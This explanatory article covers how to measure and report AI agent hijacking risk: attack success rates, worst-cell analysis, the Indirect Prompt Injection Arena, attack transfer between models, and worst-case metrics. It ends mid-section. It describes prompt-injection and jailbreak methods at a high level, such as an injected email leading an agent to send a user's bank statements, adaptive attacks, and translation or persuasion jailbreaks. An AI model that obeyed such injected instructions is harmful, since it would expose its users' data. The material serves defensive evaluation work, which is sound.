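# Worst-Cell Analysis and What Average Attack Rates Hide About AI Agents

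## Models, scaffolds, attacks and the table of results

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions. A model alone only takes in text and produces text. The software gives it instructions and tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It runs the tool calls the model writes and feeds back the results, repeating this until the job is done or a limit is reached. Companies sell agents that write code, answer email, book travel and handle customer accounts. These agents read a lot of text written by strangers and can act on it, so researchers test how often an attacker can turn one against its user. They usually publish a single percentage for each model. This percentage averages over many combinations of model, software and attack, so it can be low even when one combination fails badly.

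### The software around the model

That software is the scaffold. Many papers call it a "harness" instead, and usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for people who build agents, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and runs the tools. It adds that the makers of products such as Claude Code use "harness" for all of these together. The two layers tend to mix in practice, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that this is because the running loop keeps reassembling the instructions and tool lists.

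*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four parts that a harness must have: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; a set of tools; a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's working text; and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a hard limit or an automatic check. Each part bears on security. The tools determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. The way text is managed affects whether an attacker's words reach the model and how they are labelled. A control can block the last step of an attack that has already fooled the model.

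So a model may resist an attack in one scaffold but not in another. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) concludes that evaluating a model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent. Tests should cover a configuration, meaning one model in one scaffold with given settings and safeguards.

### An attack through the inbox

An indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight. An attacker wrote one of those emails to make the model look for the user's bank statements and send them off. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password.

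David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by separating data from commands, so that the database doesn't run the data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely, and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

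If he is right, some attacks will keep succeeding, and a test can usefully measure how many and where. In the inbox example, the outcome depends on how readily the model follows instructions it finds in an email, whether the scaffold can open the statements, whether it checks with the user before sending anything, and what the attacker wrote.

### How a test produces a rate

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the usual test. Testers simulate a workplace, a bank or a chat service and give the agent a legitimate job there. They also plant an attack in the data to try to make the agent do a second job, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the second job. The testers repeat this over many pairs of jobs and count the successful attacks.

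The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, uses the same formula. In *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents, 1,517 of 4,050 attempts reached the attacker's goal, a rate of 37.46%.

Researchers define both the numerator and the denominator of an attack success rate differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met set criteria for concealment, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists less demanding measures. One records whether a malicious entry got into an agent's memory, regardless of whether the agent acted on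 it, and another records a success if any of several rewordings worked. Figures based on such different measures do not belong in one table, and the survey recommends that researchers state the denominator and the success condition every time.

Testers can report an attempt-level rate, the share of all attempts that succeed, or a scenario-level rate, the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The choice matters because a model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. When CAISI staff went from one attempt to 25 on a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The scenario-level rate better reflects the risk from an attacker who can easily retry.

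The source of the attacks makes a bigger difference. In the same tests, the strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time against a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The testers then developed new attacks against that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. An attack refined against the system under test is called an adaptive attack. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is evidence that the system resists those attacks, but only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker with time to develop new ones.

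### The table and its averages

*Multi-factor Analysis of Variance*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, defines a factor as a variable that the experimenter sets, its levels as the values it can take, and a cell as a combination of levels, one from each factor. For AI agents, the factors are the model, the scaffold and the attack. Each cell holds the attack success rate for one model in one scaffold under one attack. The worst cell is the one with the highest rate among those tested.

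The qualifier "among those tested" matters because few tables are complete. AgentDojo is a widely used set of hijacking scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* arranges results from those scenarios in a grid of 29 models and defended variants against 1,081 test items, and about a quarter of the grid is empty.

The grand mean is the average of all the cells. The marginal mean of a level, such as one model, is the average of every cell in which that model appears, across all scaffolds and attacks. A main effect is the difference one factor makes after averaging over the others. For a single level, it equals the marginal mean minus the grand mean. If a model's cells average 8% and the whole table averages 5%, that model's main effect is +3 percentage points (pp).

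Now suppose that swapping one scaffold for another always added or removed the same number of points, whatever the model and the attack, and that the same held for swapping models and attacks. Then the averages would be enough to rebuild every cell:

**predicted cell = grand mean + model effect + scaffold effect + attack effect**

NIST gives the formula for two factors, and a third factor adds a term. A table with three models, three scaffolds and three attacks has 27 cells, but the formula describes it with only seven independent numbers. Real cells may therefore differ from the formula's predictions. The interaction is the part of a cell's result that the main effects, added together, do not predict. In real data, it is mixed with chance error because each rate is based on a limited number of attempts.

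### Twenty-seven cells and one failure

In a hypothetical test, the models are A, B and C, the scaffolds are 1, 2 and 3, and the attacks are x, y and z. The attack success rate is 90% for model A in scaffold 1 under attack x, and 2% in each of the other 26 cells. We assume these are the true rates, with no chance error.

The 27 rates add up to 26 × 2 + 90 = 142, so the grand mean is 142 / 27 = 5.3%. Model A appears in nine cells, eight at 2% and one at 90%, so its marginal mean is 106 / 9 = 11.8%. Scaffold 1 and attack x have the same marginal mean because they also include the 90% cell. The other six levels have only 2% cells, so their marginal means are exactly 2%. Subtracting the grand mean gives an effect of +6.5 percentage points for model A, scaffold 1 and attack x, and −3.3 percentage points for each of the other six levels.

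For the cell that really fails 90% of the time, the additive formula therefore predicts 5.3 + 6.5 + 6.5 + 6.5 = 24.8%. The interaction in that cell is the missing 65.2 pp. The rest of the table comes out wrong as well:

| Levels in common with the bad cell | Number of cells | True rate | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (the bad cell) | 1 | 90% | 24.8% | +65.2 pp |
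| Two | 6 | 2% | 15.0% | −13.0 pp |
| One | 12 | 2% | 5.3% | −3.3 pp |
| None | 8 | 2% | −4.5% | +6.5 pp |

Six harmless combinations come out at 15%, more than seven times their true rate, only because each shares two of its three components with the bad cell. Eight other cells get a negative rate, which is impossible. The negative rates come from triple counting. The bad cell raises the grand mean 3.3 points above the 2% rate found everywhere else. For model B in scaffold 2 under attack y, the formula subtracts 3.3 points for the model, which is already enough to give the correct rate. It then subtracts another 3.3 for the scaffold and another 3.3 for the attack, which takes the prediction below zero because plain addition has no lower limit.

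An analyst who had only the nine marginal means could do better than the additive formula by using the fact that no rate is negative. Model A's nine cells total 106 points. Scaffolds 2 and 3 each total 18 points across the whole table, so Model A's cells in those scaffolds account for at most 36 of the 106. Attacks y and z also total 18 points each, so Model A's cells in scaffold 1 under those attacks account for at most another 36. That leaves at least 34 points for the bad cell. The analyst could therefore identify the bad cell and place its rate between 34% and 100%, whereas the additive prediction is below 34%.

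Published results seldom include that much detail. One average per model would show 11.8% for A and 2% for B and C. A grid of models by scaffolds, averaged over the attacks, would reveal more, with 31.3% for A in scaffold 1. Averages hide the bad cell even more when there are more models, scaffolds and attacks. With ten of each, one cell at 90% and the other 999 at 2%, model A's average drops to 2.9% and the additive prediction for the bad cell to 4.5%.

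### What an average can rule out

The example illustrates a general limit. With N equally weighted cells, the worst cell's rate can be as high as N times the mean, up to 100%. The rates add up to N times the mean and none is negative, so no cell can exceed that total, and a cell equals it only when all the others are at zero.

For the 27-cell table, the limit is 27 × 5.3 = 142%, which is above 100% and so rules nothing out. An average over 27 cells rules out a cell at 90% only if the average is below 3.3%, and a cell at 50% only if the average is below 1.9%. Tables with more cells need lower averages. The best model in the injection competition had a rate of 0.5%, which could include one cell that fails every time among 200 of equal weight, though the average doesn't show whether such a cell exists.

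An average limits how many cells can be bad. If the mean over 27 cells is 5.3%, two cells can be at 50% or more but three cannot, because three would add up to at least 150 percentage points and all 27 cells total only 142. The worst cell is also at least as bad as the mean, so a high average always means that at least one cell is bad.

If an operator weights each cell by how often it expects that combination to occur, the highest attack rate a cell can have becomes the weighted mean divided by that cell's weight. A combination with 1% of the weight can fail every time and add only one percentage point to the mean.

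### Changes of size and changes of direction

Some interactions undermine advice based on averages more than others. Suppose that moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 10% for model A, and from 12% to 8% for model B. The effect is five times as large for A, so there is an interaction, but scaffold 2 is the better choice for both. Someone who knew only the averages (21% against 9%) would misjudge the size of the benefit but still choose correctly. The effect of a scaffold also varies in real tests. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in two scaffolds and found a difference between them of 37 points in office workflows and about one point in legal work.

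Now suppose model A keeps the same two rates as before, but model B goes from 8% in scaffold 1 to 28% in scaffold 2. Changing the scaffold then moves each model's rate by 20 points, in opposite directions. A change that helps one model and harms another is called a crossover interaction. The average over the two models is 19% in either scaffold, so the main effect of the scaffold is zero, and a reader who saw only main effects would conclude that the choice of scaffold makes no difference.

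Medical statisticians have long made the same distinction, because a drug that helps most patients may do nothing for others, or harm them. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls an interaction "quantitative" when the treatment effect differs only in size between groups, and "qualitative" when the treatment benefits one group and is ineffective or harmful in another. Its example of a quantitative interaction is tamoxifen, which helps against early breast cancer whether or not the tumour has oestrogen receptors, but helps more when it does. The medical definition of "qualitative" is slightly wider than crossover, since it includes cases where the treatment has no effect in one group. The 27-cell table is such a case, because moving from scaffold 2 to scaffold 1 is disastrous for model A under attack x and changes nothing for any other combination of model and attack.

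Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale used. Suppose a safer scaffold halves the attack rate for every model, from 40% to 20% for one and from 10% to 5% for another. The effects differ when measured in percentage points (20 and 5), which counts as an interaction, but they are identical when measured as ratios. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on measurement in psychology, points out that a change of scale can remove an interaction as long as the lines on a graph of the results do not cross. If they do cross, no change of scale can remove it, because rescaling preserves the order of the results. The interaction in the 27-cell table cannot be removed either, although its lines do not cross. In most of the table, changing the scaffold has exactly zero effect, and no change of scale can make those zero effects equal to the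 one jump from 2% to 90%.

Testers can summarise such a table in four main ways. They can report averages, the worst configuration they found, or a tail measure, which summarises the worst part of the distribution, for instance by a high quantile or the mean of the worst tenth of cells. They can also fit a statistical model that estimates the interactions alongside the main effects. The choice depends on three questions. The first is how large the interactions are in real tests, because an average loses little if they are small. The second is whether a bad cell reflects a real weakness or just chance in a cell with few attempts. The third is which summary suits a decision to deploy, given that an operator typically runs one configuration and the attacker picks the attack.

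## The case for reporting averages

An average draws on every attempt in the table, so chance affects it much less than it affects a single cell. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual measure of that chance, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If every attempt either succeeds or fails and no attempt affects another, a rate p measured on n attempts has

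**standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )**

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate will contain the true rate in about 95% of tests.

### Twenty attempts and two thousand

Suppose a table has 100 cells with 20 attempts in each, and the true attack success rate is 5% in every cell. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points for one cell and 0.49 percentage points for the average of all 2,000 attempts, because a hundred times as many attempts cut the error by a factor of ten. A tester who counts 100 successes in 2,000 attempts can be fairly sure that the overall rate is between 4% and 6%.

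One success in 20 attempts is also 5%, but here the formula gives a range from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a rate can't be negative. The formula relies on an approximation that works badly for small samples, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of model evaluations, advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact calculation gives 0.1% to 25%, so the attack might almost never succeed in this cell, or it might succeed one time in four.

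A single odd result also changes the average less than it changes a cell's rate. If the grader wrongly marks one failed attack as a success, the cell's rate rises by five percentage points and the average by 0.05.

Sometimes pooling is the only way to compare models. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models as web agents on 630 pairings of a task with an attack. They ran each pairing once, so each cell contains one success or one failure and has no useful rate. Over all 630 pairings, attacks succeeded 13% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 43% against DeepSeek-R1, with margins of error under four points. Using the same attacks on both models makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models item by item, since a test that happens to contain many hard items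 is usually hard for both, and much of that luck cancels out.

Averages are also useful for forecasting losses. If a test contains the same mix of attacks that an agent will face in use, the average is the chance that the next attack succeeds. With an average success rate of 0.5%, an operator who faces 10,000 attacks can expect about 50 to succeed.

These small standard errors are correct only if the attempts are independent, and attempts in a security test often share a scenario, an author or a wording. Miller calculated the standard error for a reading test with many questions on each passage and found it was three times what the simple formula gives. In the extreme case, where all attempts in a scenario succeed or fail together, 2,000 attempts on 40 scenarios give only as much information as 40 independent attempts. At an attack rate of 5%, the standard error is then 3.4 percentage points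 instead of 0.49.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest body of evidence on whether averages describe models fairly comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the three-week competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI companies, and it offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer from screenshots in eight.

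Of the 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. The final results exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. In the other 37, attackers succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 and against Gemini in all 37.

The attack rates come from conditions that favoured the attackers. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models.

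Average attack rates were fairly stable throughout the competition, which directly supports reporting them. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and the order of the models stayed largely the same, so a rate measured halfway through would have been a reasonable forecast for the second half. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, draws a less comforting conclusion from the same data, which is that more effort always produced more breaks.

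The Arena also shows how precise pooled rates can look. The attack success rate was 4.82% for tool use (95% interval 4.68% to 4.96%), 3.13% for computer use (2.96% to 3.31%) and 2.51% for coding (2.41% to 2.62%). These intervals are about as narrow as the formula gives for independent attempts, but the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. If the true errors were three times as large, as in Miller's reading test, the rate for tool use would still be clearly higher than the rate for coding, but the intervals for computer use and coding would overlap.

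### Attacks that transfer between models

After the competition, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model-scenario pair, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model often worked on other models, but those that had beaten a weak model seldom worked on a robust one.

| Model the attack first beat | Attacks rerun | Success on other models |
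|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents this asymmetry as a main finding. Korgul and colleagues had already seen it in their web agents. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that beat GPT-5, their most robust model, also beat each of the others, compared with 39.1% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1, their weakest.

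Part of the asymmetry is arithmetic. In the web-agent test, 80 attacks worked on GPT-5, 128 worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 72 worked on both. Those 72 are 90% of GPT-5's total but only 56% of Claude's. Two models with different totals will always show a gap like this, even if their weaknesses are unrelated. But Claude was vulnerable to 20% of all the attacks and to 90% of those that worked on GPT-5, so the two models' weaknesses overlap far more than chance would explain.

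This overlap suggests that models and attacks lie on a single scale. If so, changing the mix of attacks can change the models' average attack success rates but cannot reverse their order. Suppose attacks w, x, y and z are in order of increasing strength, and an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Only z succeeds against model A, while y and z succeed against model B, and x, y and z against model C. If the four attacks are equally common, the average rates are 25%, 50% and 75%. If attackers instead use y 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the rates become 10%, 80% and 90%. No mix can reverse the order because every attack that succeeds against A also succeeds against B, and every attack that succeeds against B also succeeds against C.

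On such a scale there are no crossover interactions between models and attacks, meaning that no attack reverses the order of two models. The gap between two models can still vary by attack, but a buyer who picks the model with the lowest average on one mix of attacks will never find that another model does better on a different mix. The averages themselves are much less stable than the order. Model B's rate rose from 50% to 80% when the mix changed, so an average from one mix is a poor forecast for another even when the single scale holds perfectly.

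### How far the single scale holds

The pattern in the Arena is strong but imperfect. Attacks that beat Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas a perfect pattern would require 100%. Some of the shortfall is chance, because the organisers ran each attack once per model, and even the model an attack had originally beaten often resisted it the second time. Dziemian's conclusion that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything" is plausible for someone with several such attacks, but it overstates what a single attack can do.

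The most striking row of the table is also based on only 44 attacks. Even if those attacks were independent, the 44% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 points. All of the scored successes against Opus came from 13 scenarios, which may be easy to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt a method that worked on one model for use on others, which the organisers acknowledge may have inflated the transfer rates.

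Some models' rankings changed when the attacks changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the competition, but in the rerun it fell to 45% of attacks, fewer than Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Attacks on it also succeeded more often in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%). In Korgul and colleagues' test, Llama 4 Maverick resisted 26% of the attacks that beat GPT-5, although its overall attack success rate was higher than GPT-5's. It completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted some attacks because it couldn't carry them out. The most effective kind of persuasion also varied by model. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was most vulnerable to appeals to authority, and GPT-5 to appeals to what other people do.

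Automated attacks fit the scale less well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes attack text that a program had tuned against a small Qwen model. The text succeeded 25–36% of the time on a larger Qwen model and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single scale would predict the low rates on those two robust models. It accounts less well for the results on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 30% of the attacks in the web-agent test succeeded but at most 7.7% of the tuned attacks did. Whether a model belonged to the same family as the original target seems to have mattered more than its general resistance.

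Tests of other safety behaviour give further reason for doubt. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. They hid a fifth of the results from 81 models and tried to predict them from the rest. Three scores per model, for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and copyright requests, predicted the hidden results clearly better than any single score. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared models across eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. A model's strictness in refusing was almost unrelated to its truthfulness. Neither project tested hijacked agents, and there is no obvious reason why refusing and telling the truth should go together. The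 HarmBench result is a bigger problem for defenders of averages, because all of its items are supposed to test much the same thing.

The transfer results are good evidence that crossovers between models and hand-written attacks are uncommon, but they don't cover scaffolds. Each Arena scenario had its own fixed set-up, so the reruns show how models and attacks combine but not what happens when the same model moves to different software. Transfer rates also don't measure the size of an interaction, as a variance breakdown or an equivalence test would.

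### What the average is an average of

Critics of averages also object, more basically, that however many attempts a test includes, its average has no clear meaning until the tester says which cases went into it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity and complain that testers rarely define that quantity. A definition has to cover what counts as success, how common each of the attacker's goals is, the conditions of the attack (such as what the attacker knows), and how the results of repeated tries combine into one.

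Chouldechova and colleagues use examples from jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model answer a request it should refuse. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one. The new method produced 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the established method produced only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other.

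They also show that grading errors can make equally safe systems look different. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. More attempts would shrink the standard error but would not remove the false 14-point gap.

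An October 2026 study by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, shows how much such choices matter. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the responses in three ways. Translating the requests into languages with little training data ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when another language model judged whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English. Under that stricter judge, persuasion ranked first, at 52.7%.

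The number of tries mattered too. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a method based on fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. After the researchers limited both to five responses per request and cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, it lost by 16% to 66%. The overall average also changed with the requests counted. It was 68.3% under the refusal-phrase test, or 62.1% if it included the requests sent without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that "a reported average must state which cases it includes".

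Their results contain some comfort for the other side, however. The ranking of the attack methods changed with the judge, but the ranking of the models did not. Averaging over the eight methods gives:

| How the responses were judged | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model with detailed criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

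Vicuna is the weakest model and Llama the most robust in every row, as a single scale would predict, although the levels differ severalfold. Evidence from three small, old models can't settle the matter. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two kinds of test ranked the models differently.

The same problem affects averages for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 Sol model as about 0.05% for attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in outside content. An equal mix would average 1.9%, which describes neither kind of attack. In the Arena, the mix depended on which models and scenarios participants chose to attack. Three models could not read images, so their averages leave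 out computer use, the setting in which Gemini did worst. The organisers warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of real-world security.

### Defining the population and publishing the weights

Defenders of averages can accept all of this and answer that the fault lies in careless averaging. Chouldechova and colleagues still accept rates, but ask testers to define the quantity first, compare only like with like, check that the test cases fit the definition, and report the judge's errors separately for each system. NIST's *New Report* (2026) gives similar advice and separates performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have a larger margin of error because they must allow for chance in which questions the benchmark contains, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but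 not on the wider population.

The relevant population for an agent is the attacks it will face in its job. A tester can estimate how common each kind is, weight the cells accordingly, and publish both the weights and the separate rates so that readers with other needs can substitute their own weights. For example, if an operator expects half of all attacks to come through tools and half through computer use, reweighting the Arena's figures raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's average from 8.5% to about 12.6% and Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to about 0.9%. Opus's rate is still far lower, so the choice between them doesn't depend on exact weights.

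Separate rates also show when the weights determine which model has the lower average. Suppose direct attacks succeed 1% of the time and indirect attacks 10% of the time against one model, while the rates for another are 4% and 6%. The first model has the lower average only if more than 57% of attacks are direct. An operator may well know whether direct attacks will exceed that share, even if it can't forecast the exact mix.

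Weighting cells unequally loses some of the precision gained by pooling them. In the table of 100 cells with 20 attempts each, the average has a standard error of 0.49 pp when all cells count equally. If one cell carries half the weight, the standard error rises to 2.4 pp, because half of the average now depends on only 20 attempts. Testers can avoid this by running more attempts in the cells with the most weight, provided they choose the weights before the test.

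The harder problem is that exposure changes. Weights based on last year's attacks are a sound guide to accidents and to attackers who try the same thing on everyone, but an attacker who finds the one combination that fails will use it again.

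## The case for reporting the worst configuration

The security argument is that attackers choose which attacks to use. An average gives the success rate for a fixed mix of attacks, but someone who finds an attack that works has no reason to use the others. The operator also has to pick a model, a scaffold and safeguards first, and attackers can then study the product and look for whatever beats it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a defence should be judged by how it holds up against the "strongest possible attacker".

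Suppose three attacks each succeed 10% of the time against configuration P, while against configuration Q two of them never succeed and the third succeeds 24% of the time. Q has the lower average success rate, 8% compared with 10% for P, but an attacker who has studied Q will use only the third attack and succeed 24% of the time. No attack on P succeeds more than 10% of the time. On this view, testers should report each configuration's highest rate, and operators should pick the configuration whose highest rate is lowest, which game theorists call the minimax choice.

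### Average and maximum risk

Researchers worked out the difference between the two measures on image classifiers, before anyone was selling AI agents. A change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied classifiers that face several types of change, such as faint noise on the pixels or a small rotation. For n types of change, let L(i, x) be 1 if some change of type i makes the classifier mislabel image x, and 0 if none does. Their two error rates are then:

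**average risk = mean over all images x of [ L(1, x) + … + L(n, x) ] / n**

**maximum risk = mean over all images x of [ the largest of L(1, x), …, L(n, x) ]**

Average risk describes an attacker who picks the type of change at random, and maximum risk describes one who picks the best type for each image. Maximum risk is always at least as high as average risk. Tramèr and Boneh find the average useful for studying trade-offs between types of robustness, but consider the maximum more natural for security.

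The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be very large. One of their models, trained to read handwritten digits despite small rotations and shifts, read about 95% of the images correctly under those changes but none under pixel noise. Its accuracy averaged 47.3% over the two types of attack, which sounds like partial protection, but was zero against an attacker free to choose between them.

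For a model trained against both types, however, the figures were 87.6% and 83.8%. Tramèr and Boneh infer that, on most images, such models resist either every type of change or none. When weaknesses overlap like this, reporting only the average leaves out little information.

### The worst average that any weights can give

The maximum also avoids the problem that attackers can make the weights in an average obsolete. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide a classifier's data into groups and define

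**worst-group risk = the largest of [ mean loss in group 1, …, mean loss in group m ]**

The worst group's average loss is also the highest average loss that any mixture of the groups can produce. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, and it equals that component when all the weight is on the worst group. For an agent, the highest rate in a configuration's row of the table is likewise a ceiling on its average under any mix of the tested attacks, so an operator can use it even without being able to forecast the mix.

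Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background when recognising a waterbird. They did not consider an attacker. Their groups were the four combinations of bird type and background, which are cells in the sense used here. A standard model classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. On celebrity photographs classified by hair colour, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

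The worst-group figure also gives developers something to improve. With a strong penalty against overfitting, a bird classifier trained in the usual way reached 95.7% accuracy on average and 21.3% in its worst group. Training the model to minimise the loss in its worst group instead raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, while the average barely changed, at 96.6%.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, many published defences for image classifiers had failed soon after publication because their developers had tested them with weak or badly tuned attacks. To address this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It counts an image as a failure if at least one of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models whose output does not vary from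 run to run, and for all but one they measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

One of these models shows why they didn't average across attacks. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. One of the four attacks had no effect, leaving accuracy at 79.3%, while another reduced it to 20.4%. Accuracy averages 43.0% over the four attacks, but an attacker who could choose among them for each image would reduce it to 18.5%. Including the ineffective attack raised the average without making the model any safer.

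### Three meanings of "worst case"

Testers of agents use "worst case" for three different quantities:

- **The worst cell** is the highest rate for any one combination of model, scaffold and attack.
- **The worst attack overall** is the attack with the highest rate after averaging over all models and scaffolds.
- **The worst attack per scenario** allows a different attack in each scenario. For one configuration, it gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds.

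In the earlier table of 27 cells, the worst cell has an attack rate of 90%. Attack x has the highest average rate, but that average is only 11.8% because eight of the nine combinations of model and scaffold resist it. A developer could report the average for "the strongest attack" and still hide the 90% cell.

Choosing a new attack for each scenario can make just as much difference. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on one configuration in four scenarios:

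| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | 50% |
| Attack 2 | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds | 50% |
| Better attack for each scenario | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |

If two attacks each succeed in a different half of the scenarios, the average success rate and the worst single attack's rate are both 50%, but every scenario is vulnerable. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for combining attacks on image classifiers, warns that the worst single attack can understate the true error rate by almost 100 percentage points. For example, if each of 100 attacks worked in a different one of 100 scenarios, each attack would have a success rate of 1%, but every scenario would be vulnerable.

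*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing the best attack for each example, partly to prevent inconclusive comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another. It adds, though, that the best single attack often gives almost the same answer. Croce and Hein's main results for the same kind of model support this, since letting the attacker choose for each image never lowered accuracy more than 2.2 points below the best single attack.

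The right measure depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who sends the same email to thousands of companies cannot adapt it to each one, so the worst single attack is a fair measure of the threat. The per-scenario measure is a closer fit for an attacker who targets one company and can keep sending emails, because it assumes that the attacker either knows which attack will work or can try them all.

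### The CAISI experiment

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute provided an early demonstration for agents in the test that raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. They tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The model is now two years old, so the rates are of historical interest, but the method is still instructive.

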